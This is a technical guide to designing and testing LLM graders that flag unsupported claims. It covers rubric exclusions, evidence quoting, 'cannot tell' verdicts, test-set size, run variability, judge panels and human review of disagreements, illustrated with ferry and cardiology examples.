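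A rubric for mixed tasks can let the answer go beyond the context in some tasks but not others. The prompt in *Play Favorites* counts an answer as unfaithful only if it clearly contradicts the context, or if the task requires an answer based on the context, as a summary does. For other tasks, the model may use its own knowledge. This distinction is useful, but the condition about summaries describes only the task, so read literally, it makes every summary unfaithful. A safer wording is "For a summary, also flag anything that the context neither states nor implies." *Play Favorites* does not compare different wordings of its prompts.

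Graders may still use some outside knowledge when the rubric forbids it. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) reports that language models used as fact-checkers often kept their verdict after the researchers removed the evidence for it, which suggests that the models relied partly on memory.

### Exclusions with limits

An exclusion can remove a whole class of false positives, but it can also hide real errors of the same class. The *MISHAP-Bench* prompt for knowledge questions therefore limits its exclusions. For example, the judge should accept a guess that the answer labels as one, but words such as "approximately" do not excuse a specific figure that the model had no way of knowing. Mishearing the clip does not count as invention, because the prompt covers only invented facts about the world.

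The exclusions for the ferry answer need similar limits:

- Omissions: accept an answer that leaves out the halt, but flag a claim that is false because of the halt.
- Style: accept a change of tone, but flag a change in numbers, dates, causes or certainty.
- Citation format: accept an unfamiliar abbreviation, but flag a wrong document or page.

Each exclusion needs its own test, because a grader may ignore it, as the judge in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* mostly ignored reversed criteria.

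Longer instructions can also make a judge stricter. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared 60 judges, which combined ten models with three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort. The judges checked 600 answers to difficult exam questions and were given the correct answers. Average accuracy was 96.5% and rarely changed much with the design. But with detailed prompts, the share of mistakes that were wrong answers accepted fell by 28.9 percentage points, so a larger share were correct answers rejected.

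The detailed prompts added principles, examples and a reasoning procedure all at once, so it is unclear which of them caused the result. The average judge also made only about 21 mistakes in 600 answers, and many of the reference labels came from agreement among the judges themselves. Still, a team cannot assume that a long list of exclusions will make its grader more lenient.

### Evidence before the verdict

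If a grader has to copy the claim and the nearest passage, a simple text search can confirm that both quotations are real. For example, if the grader objects to the claim that "the engines broke down" and those words aren't in the answer, the team can discard the flag automatically. For this to work, the grader should quote the original answer, not a claim that a splitter has rewritten.

Looking for a passage may also help the grader find information it would otherwise miss. The instruction should allow several passages, since the inference about fare income needs both the flat fare and the passenger numbers. It should also allow "none" as an answer, or the grader may treat a loosely related sentence as evidence.

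It is unknown whether asking a grader for more work before its verdict reduces false positives. Spiliopoulou and colleagues ask for an explanation before the answer, but do not test the grader without one. The "evidence-first" rubric of Ba and colleagues does not answer the question either. The extra work could increase both correct and false flags, as step-by-step reasoning did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on FINAL.

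A grader may also quote a real passage without using it to reach its verdict. Deleting the quoted passage from the source and running the grader again tests this directly. If the notice no longer gives the fare, the grader should no longer accept the claim that fare income fell.

### "Cannot tell" and separate verdicts

With only two verdicts, a grader has to guess when its evidence is incomplete. A rubric can add "cannot tell" as a third verdict, but it has to restrict when the grader can use it. "Cannot tell" is right if the search returned only half of the notice, but if the grader has the whole notice and it does not mention diesel ignition, the claim is absent.

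In *MISHAP-Bench*, the judge records whether its web searches confirm the specifics in an answer, refute them, or are "insufficient". Insufficient evidence does not decide the verdict by itself. But Soi and colleagues also instruct the judge to flag an answer that contradicts its own knowledge, even if the searches are insufficient. This could bring back the false positives that Farrow and colleagues found when GPT-4.1 judged from memory whether studies existed.

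Taranukhin and Shwartz propose labels for legal citations that separate several reasons for doubt. A source may not address the claim, may not apply to the case, or may conflict with other authorities. A reviewer can act on these reasons more easily than on "cannot tell", because each calls for a different next step.

A "cannot tell" option can make a grader look better than it is. The grader in the first section raised 67 flags on 1,000 claims, 18 of them correct. Suppose it now answers "cannot tell" on 30 of the 49 false positives and 4 of the correct flags. Precision rises from 27% to 42%, but sensitivity falls from 90% to 70% if nobody checks the uncertain claims. If people check those as well as the remaining flags, they still have to read 67 claims. A report should therefore give the number of "cannot tell" verdicts beside both error rates. A grader may also rarely use the option. For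 example, GPT-5.5 marked only 7 of 180 unconfirmed references as needing a human check.

Answers that admit uncertainty need their own label. *CHORD* (2026) has its judge label each answer as correct, hallucinated or abstaining before reducing the labels to two, so that admitting uncertainty does not count as a confident error.

The grader can also give separate verdicts on whether a citation exists, whether it is relevant, and whether it supports the claim. A citation can pass the first two and fail the third, as in the legal example about appeal deadlines. The team still has to decide which combinations of verdicts lead to a flag. If a single "no" is enough, extra questions add false positives just as extra rules do.

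### Building the test set

A test set needs harmless cases for each feature that might draw a false positive, and real errors beside them. Matched pairs are a good start, because a grader cannot get both halves right by flagging everything or nothing:

| Feature | Grader should accept | Grader should flag |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The ferry did not run for eleven weeks in spring 2024. | The ferry did not run for twelve weeks in spring 2024. |
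| Inference | Fare income fell by €205,000. | Fare income fell by €250,000. |
| Omission | The ferry carried 371,000 passengers in 2024. | The ferry carried passengers in every week of 2024. |
| Style | Only 371,000 passengers used the ferry in 2024. | A record 371,000 passengers used the ferry in 2024. |
| Citation format | The figures come from VF-AR24:12. | The figures come from VF-AR23:12. |

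The test set should include real answers that people have labelled, some of them with genuine citations, as well as invented pairs. Valjakka and colleagues tested seven judges on simple cases that covered the rules of the factual-correctness prompt, and all seven passed. But when Llama 3 8B applied the same prompt to real model outputs, it missed 65% of the bad answers.

The team should divide the cases into two parts before it writes the rubric. It can read the first part freely, revise the rubric in response to it and take examples from it. It should hold back the second part and use it only to measure error rates. All cases about the same document should go in the same part, or the rubric's examples may reveal the answers to held-back cases. If the team changes the rubric because of a held-back case, it should move that case to the first part and replace it.

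Soi and colleagues used the same annotated responses to find disagreements, choose examples and measure agreement, so agreement on new responses may be somewhat lower than their final 90.1%.

The team should report both error rates for every revision, because a combined score can hide a change in strictness. The team should also rerun the whole test when the grading model changes, even if the rubric does not. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that changing the model shifted the share of mistakes that were wrongly accepted answers by up to 56.1 percentage points.

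### How many cases are enough?

If a grader flags none of the harmless cases, the rule of three gives an upper limit for its false positive rate at 95% confidence:

| Harmless cases, none flagged | The false positive rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,150 | 0.26% |

The figure for 10 cases comes from the exact formula because the shortcut is inaccurate for small samples. At the rate in the last row, a grader would fail about 5% of good 20-claim answers. Few teams can label that many cases for every revision, so most cannot show that a grader is safe for long answers when a single flag fails the whole answer.

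A single false positive raises the limits to about 8% for 60 cases and 1.6% for 300. The limits apply only to the set as a whole. Sixty cases spread over six features leave ten for each, so a grader could flag none of the ten cases with unfamiliar citations and still wrongly flag a quarter of such citations in use. To limit the rate for each feature to 5%, the team needs 60 cases per feature.

The calculation assumes independent cases, and sixty variations on one notice give much less information than sixty claims about different documents. A set of deliberately awkward cases will probably overstate the false positive rate on ordinary text, so the team also needs a random sample of real claims.

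The same arithmetic applies to misses. A grader that catches all 60 real errors in a test could still miss 5% of similar ones. If it catches 90 of 100, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 83% to 94%.

Comparing two rubrics takes fewer cases if both are tested on the same ones, because only the changed verdicts matter. Suppose a revision removes 15 false positives from the harmless cases and adds 5 new ones. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test, which Valjakka and colleagues used to compare prompts. A team should run it separately on the harmless cases and the real errors, since a single test of overall accuracy could hide an increase in missed errors.

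### Choosing between two versions

Suppose the current rubric gives a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. A revision halves the false positive rate to 2.5%, but sensitivity falls to 80%. For 10,000 claims, the results depend on how many are unsupported:

| True rate of unsupported claims | False positives | Misses | Revision is better if a miss costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 490 → 245 | 20 → 40 | 12 false positives |
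| 10% | 450 → 225 | 100 → 200 | 2.3 false positives |
| 40% | 300 → 150 | 400 → 800 | 0.4 false positives |

The last column divides the false positives avoided by the misses added. In general, the revision is better if

cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false positive < [(1 − true rate) × fall in false positive rate] ÷ [true rate × rise in miss rate]

Suppose a reviewer needs 5 minutes to dismiss a false positive, and a missed error causes 30 minutes of work later. If the true rate of unsupported claims is 2%, the revision saves 1,225 minutes of review and adds 600 minutes of later work, so the team should adopt it. At 10%, it saves 1,125 minutes but adds 3,000, so the team should keep the old rubric.

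The same calculation shows how much the grading model matters in the experiment by Valjakka and colleagues. With GPT-5-mini, the factual-correctness prompt avoided 197 false positives and added 51 misses, so it was better unless a miss did more harm than about 3.9 false positives. With Llama 3 8B, it avoided 190 and added 152, so the limit was only 1.25. About 45% of the answers in that test were bad. If only 2% were bad and the error rates stayed the same, the limits would rise to about 150 and 49.

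False positives do more harm when a system rewrites flagged claims without human review. In the cardiology study, rewriting turned 15 of the 75 wrongly refuted claims into errors. If an error introduced this way is as harmful as one the grader missed, five false positives do about as much harm as one miss. At a true rate of 2%, this ratio would favour the revision by a wide margin.

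## Which false positives remain whatever the prompt says?

Some false positives remain even when the rubric is clear. For example, the cardiology grader wrongly labeled 235 claims as refuted, although it was instructed to refute only claims that a passage clearly contradicts.

To find out why a particular false positive persists, a team can change one thing at a time:

| Cause | Test | Ferry example |
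|---|---|---|
| Ignored instruction | The flag breaks a clear line in the rubric | The grader objects that the answer leaves out the €5 fare, although the rubric excludes omissions |
| Missing evidence | The flag disappears when someone pastes in the right passage | The search missed the sentence about the flat fare |
| Difficult inference | A stronger model accepts the claim from the same passages | The grader has the fare and the passenger numbers but does not combine them |
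| Random variation | The same grader accepts the claim in other runs | The grader flags "swapped" for "replaced" in two runs out of five |
| No agreed answer | Informed people disagree too | The answer describes eleven weeks as "almost a quarter of the year" |

One false positive can have several causes. A grader with poor passages, for instance, may also waver between runs.

### Ignored instructions

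The omission flags in FINAL suggest that graders sometimes ignore their instructions, but some of the prompts didn't explicitly rule out omissions. Two newer studies tested specific instructions.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied judges that check clinical notes against consultation transcripts. One judge, which their company uses commercially, had the line "omissions are NOT errors" in its prompt. This line did not reduce flags. With it, the judge flagged 16.4% of the notes from which the researchers had removed a fact, compared with 13.1% without it, and it flagged 12.1% of complete notes in both cases. The judge rarely detected omissions even without the line, so the line had few flags to prevent. An instruction to report omissions raised the share of incomplete notes flagged to 25.6%, with no increase for complete notes.

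In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) paired 2,458 research reports and coding sessions with one requirement each and asked 18 models whether the output met it. The strongest models sometimes made mistakes by adding conditions of their own, such as particular wording. GPT-5.4 often treated optional steps as compulsory on coding tasks but was more often too lenient on research reports, so an instruction that corrects its behaviour on one kind of task could make it worse on the other.

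Peng and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the judge to accept equivalent wording. They tested it with six models on both kinds of task, and balanced accuracy fell in nine of the twelve combinations, by up to 8.1 percentage points. In those nine, the miss rate rose by more than any drop in the false-positive rate. The comparison used only a fifth of the benchmark, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance.

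### Missing evidence and difficult inferences

Changing the prompt cannot supply a passage that the search missed, or a study that appeared after the grader's training. A better search might, and Masimov and colleagues compared four versions of the search. The coarse version kept each guideline table whole, while the fine version made each recommendation a separate passage. The other two also used the fine passages, but one searched only the relevant guideline and the other searched only the relevant sections of it.

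| Search | Flags | Real errors among them | Precision | Distinct real errors caught (of 59) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse passages | 141 | 63 | 44.7% | 42 |
| Fine passages | 154 | 72 | 46.8% | 42 |
| Fine, relevant guideline only | 157 | 71 | 45.2% | 43 |
| Fine, relevant sections only | 154 | 78 | 50.6% | 47 |

Limiting the search to the relevant guideline did not help, but narrowing it further to the relevant sections raised precision from 45.2% to 50.6%. It also caught more real errors, so the gain did not come simply from a higher threshold for flagging. However, a difference of 5 points between two sets of about 155 flags could easily arise by chance. Masimov and colleagues also knew which sections were relevant because they had written each question from them. A deployed system might have to guess the section, and a wrong guess would leave out the evidence.

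A grader can also have the right passage and still flag a claim that follows from it, as with the missed deductions in FINAL. A rubric can allow simple arithmetic, but it can't ensure that the grader does it correctly. Changing the model while keeping the passages fixed can separate this problem from poor retrieval.

### A stronger judge with the same passages

Masimov and colleagues did this for all 606 flags. GPT-5.4 received the same prompt and the same passages as the original grader, GPT-4.1-mini:

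| Audit's classification | Refuted by GPT-4.1-mini | Also refuted by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Real error | 284 | 234 |
| Consistent with the guideline | 235 | 113 |
| Supported by another source | 50 | 21 |
| Follows another version of the guideline | 37 | 15 |
| Total | 606 | 383 |

Suppose the system flagged a claim only if both models refuted it. Precision would change as follows:

- GPT-4.1-mini alone: 284 ÷ 606 = 47%
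- both models: 234 ÷ 383 = 61%

This is a calculation from the paper's table. Masimov and colleagues did not run a system with this rule. In a loop that rewrites claims, fewer flags in one round would also change the later rounds.

The rule would remove 173 false positives and 50 correct flags. By the comparison in the previous section, it is worth adopting if a miss does less harm than about 3.5 false positives. The extra checking is cheap, since the 906 verdicts that Masimov and colleagues collected from GPT-5.4 cost $6.34, or 0.7 cents each.

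GPT-5.4 did not refute 122 of the 235 correct claims that GPT-4.1-mini had refuted, so about half of the wrong flags depended on something other than the prompt and the passages. GPT-5.4's greater ability may explain the difference, but so may chance, because a second run of GPT-4.1-mini might also have accepted some of the claims it refuted the first time. Telling these explanations apart would require running GPT-4.1-mini again on the same passages.

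The 113 correct claims that both models refuted are harder to explain. The passages may have been misleading. When the search was limited to relevant sections, GPT-5.4 did not refute 68.8% of the wrongly flagged claims, compared with 52% overall, which suggests that better passages would have prevented some of these errors. Some of the audit's labels may also be wrong, since no clinician confirmed them. Many flags repeat the same claim, so the 113 may come from far fewer distinct claims.

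### Verdicts that change between runs

Graders can give different verdicts on identical input. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the same 50 pairs of answers ten times each, with temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. Two runs on the same pair disagreed 6.4% of the time on average. All the disagreement came from 10 pairs, where two runs disagreed about a third of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that about 14% of such verdicts would change on a rerun at a temperature of 1.0.

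The judges in both studies chose the better of two answers, which may be a less stable judgement than whether a source supports a claim. But Fox and colleagues found similar consistency when judges looked for errors in single notes. Their judges gave the same verdict on the same note across runs 93.2% of the time.

In the cardiology study, a single run caught 36% to 41% of the 59 distinct real errors, depending on the search, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. About 12% of the errors caught by any run were caught by all three. Much of this variation may come from the answers, because GPT-5.4 wrote a new one for each run and an error in one might not appear in the next, so grading one answer three times would probably raise sensitivity less than this.

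### Cases with no agreed answer

A prompt can settle some disputes by setting a convention, for example that true background facts are acceptable, but it can't settle cases on which the people who wrote the rubric would disagree. Benchmarks often leave these cases out, as FINAL did. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of their candidate requirements as ambiguous or impossible to verify, and two groups of annotators still disagreed on 9.6% of the rest. Error rates from such benchmarks may therefore understate how often graders are wrong on ordinary material.

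A grader may decide a case that the rubric leaves open. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), judges compared pairs of responses on five pass-or-fail criteria. The rubric allowed a response to win only if it did at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. If each response was better on at least one criterion, neither could win, even if one passed more criteria overall. The judges sometimes picked a winner anyway. In all 577 of these unsupported choices that did not depend on the order of the responses, they chose the response that passed more criteria.

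### Pooling flags or requiring agreement

A team that runs a grader several times has to decide how to combine the verdicts. Suppose a grader catches 60% of unsupported claims and flags 3% of supported ones in each run, and its errors are independent between runs. With 980 supported and 20 unsupported claims, three runs would give these results:

| Rule | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
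|---|---|---|---|
| One run only | 12 | 29 | 29% |
| Flag if any run flags | 19 | 86 | 18% |
| Flag if at least two runs flag | 13 | 3 | 83% |
| Flag if all three runs flag | 4 | Fewer than 1 | 99% |

Pooling the flags from all runs raises sensitivity because each run is another chance to catch an error. It also adds false positives, since any run can flag a correct claim and correct claims far outnumber incorrect ones.

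The same thing happens when a system pools the flags of two different judges. GPT-5.4 also rechecked 300 claims that the cardiology grader had accepted, and refuted 11 of them. The internist found that 3 of those 11 claims were wrong. A system that flagged a claim whenever either judge refuted it would have caught 3 more errors in this sample, but also produced 8 more false positives.

Requiring a majority looks very good in the table because the errors there are independent. More votes average out random errors but leave consistent ones. If the grader misreads the same paraphrase every time, all three runs will flag it and the vote will change nothing. Peng and colleagues found that repeated votes by the same judge improved its score, but most of the gain came within three to five votes.

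Masimov and colleagues' four searches allow a different kind of vote, with the same grader but different passages. Over all three runs, these were the distinct claims that drew flags:

| Searches that led to a flag | Distinct claims | Real errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50 | 13 | 26% |
| Two | 35 | 8 | 23% |
| Three | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| All four | 55 | 31 | 56% |

A claim flagged with all four searches is more than twice as likely to be a real error as one flagged with only one search. But requiring searches to agree also discards many real errors. Keeping only the claims flagged with at least three searches would raise precision from 37% to 51% but lose 21 of the 59 real errors (36%), and requiring all four would lose 28. The second judge also raised precision by 14 points but lost only 18% of correct flags, although the comparison is rough because one calculation counts distinct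 claims and the other counts every flag.

The grader flagged 55 claims whichever of the four searches supplied its passages. Of these flags, 18 were false positives, because the claims were consistent with the guideline.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Using different models should help more than running one model repeatedly, but only if the models make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which had to pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. To express what this does to a panel, they use a standard formula for the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of information:

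effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

For the three judges, this gives 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely more often than a single judge. Adding weaker models with different errors to a panel of six strong ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. Accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the three-judge panel's 93.3%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the best single judge beat a panel of nine because weaker judges with similar errors diluted its vote.

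Peng and colleagues are more optimistic about combining models. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding tasks. The errors were probably still not independent. If "overlap" means the share of two models' combined errors that both made, independent errors at these accuracies would overlap by only about 4% and 7%. How much a panel helps seems to depend on the task, so a team should measure it on its own labelled cases before paying for extra judges.

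### Trained detectors and new cutoffs

A team can also train a detector on labelled examples instead of describing the task in a prompt. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that its 8-billion-parameter detector outperformed GPT-5.2 and o3 across 12 tasks. A better overall score does not necessarily mean fewer false positives, and training can cause false positives of its own. *Fast and Faithful* (2026) warns that a detector becomes too pessimistic if nearly all of its training answers contain hallucinations. Revising a rubric only in response to misses creates a similar problem.

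Training may also improve graders only a little. Hossain and colleagues trained three small models as judges with reinforcement learning, and the models' average accuracy rose only from 61.3% to 62.0%.

The main advantage of a trained detector may be its cost. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared two classifiers, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with inexpensive language models on essays, chatbot replies and other material. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much, but were significantly more accurate than Jev in only 4 of 27 comparisons and than the Decider in only 5.

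But the two kinds of judge made many of the same mistakes. On Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Letting Jev decide the clear cases and sending uncertain ones to one of these language models therefore improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. Some of the shared errors may be labeling mistakes, since the judges agreed with one another more than with the human ratings on most of the material.

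Changing the cutoff takes less work than training. Fox and colleagues tested a method that extracts about 62 facts from each transcript and flags the note unless it contains them all. It flagged 98.7% of complete notes, because no normal note contains every detail of a conversation. With a new cutoff on the same scores, it flagged 10.0% of complete notes and 20.9% of notes with a missing fact. This is still poor, but the best conventional judge caught only 8.3% of the incomplete notes at a false positive rate of 6.5%.

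### Sending disagreements to people

When two judges disagree, a person can decide. In the cardiology study, GPT-5.4 did not confirm 223 of the 606 flags. A reviewer who read those and always decided correctly would discard the 173 that were not real errors and keep the 50 that were. Precision would rise to 66%, because 284 of the remaining 433 flags would be real errors. The flags on the 113 correct claims that both models refuted would remain, because the reviewer would not see them.

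Disagreement between the models also helps to find missed errors. The internist found that 3 of the 11 accepted claims that GPT-5.4 disputed were wrong, compared with 2 of 89 that it did not dispute. Reviewing only the disputed claims is therefore efficient, but it would probably leave about two thirds of the missed errors unfound, because 289 of the 300 claims in the full sample were undisputed. These estimates rest on five wrong claims.

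### What another prompt revision can still do

Rewording a grader's prompt often changes how readily it flags text without making it better at telling good text from bad. Fox and colleagues added a clause about completeness to a judge's prompt and tested it on 300 medical texts, about half of which contained an error. With the clause, the judge caught 96.8% of the errors, up from 87.8%, but it also flagged 72.9% of the correct texts, up from 52.8%. With or without the clause, the chance that it rated a faulty text as more suspicious than a correct one was about 80%.

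An automatic search for better prompts did not help either. It tried rewrites and kept those that scored best on notes from 20 consultations. For a judge that checked facts one by one, the winning prompt raised the share of note pairs ranked correctly by 5.2 percentage points on those consultations but lowered it by 2.3 points on 47 new ones.

Still, revising the prompt costs almost nothing, and the right revision can help more than any of the remedies above. For example, the factual-correctness prompt that Valjakka and colleagues tested removed most of GPT-5.4's false positives. A team should therefore make sure its prompt sets the intended standard before paying for a second judge.

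Instructions about procedure may also work better than instructions about strictness. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026), judges wrote down their evidence and committed to it before choosing between two summaries. This made their choices less sensitive to irrelevant labels, such as which type of system had written each summary, but the study did not measure how often judges wrongly flagged claims as unsupported.

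Newer models may follow exclusions better than the 2024 models in FINAL. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, the best model scored 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on coding, about the same as human annotators (94.5% and 90.5%). But those tests used requirements that the researchers had screened for clarity, and none of the studies discussed here tests older and newer models on the same exclusion.

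How much a model can reason before it answers also affects whether it can follow a prompt. One prompt from Fox and colleagues' automatic search told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. Without reasoning, the judge did little better than chance, flagging 23.0% of incomplete notes and 21.9% of complete ones. With reasoning and a new cutoff, it flagged 36.9% of incomplete notes and 6.2% of complete ones. A team that had tested the prompt only without reasoning would have rejected it. However, Fox and colleagues chose the new cutoff after seeing the results, so it may do less well on new notes.
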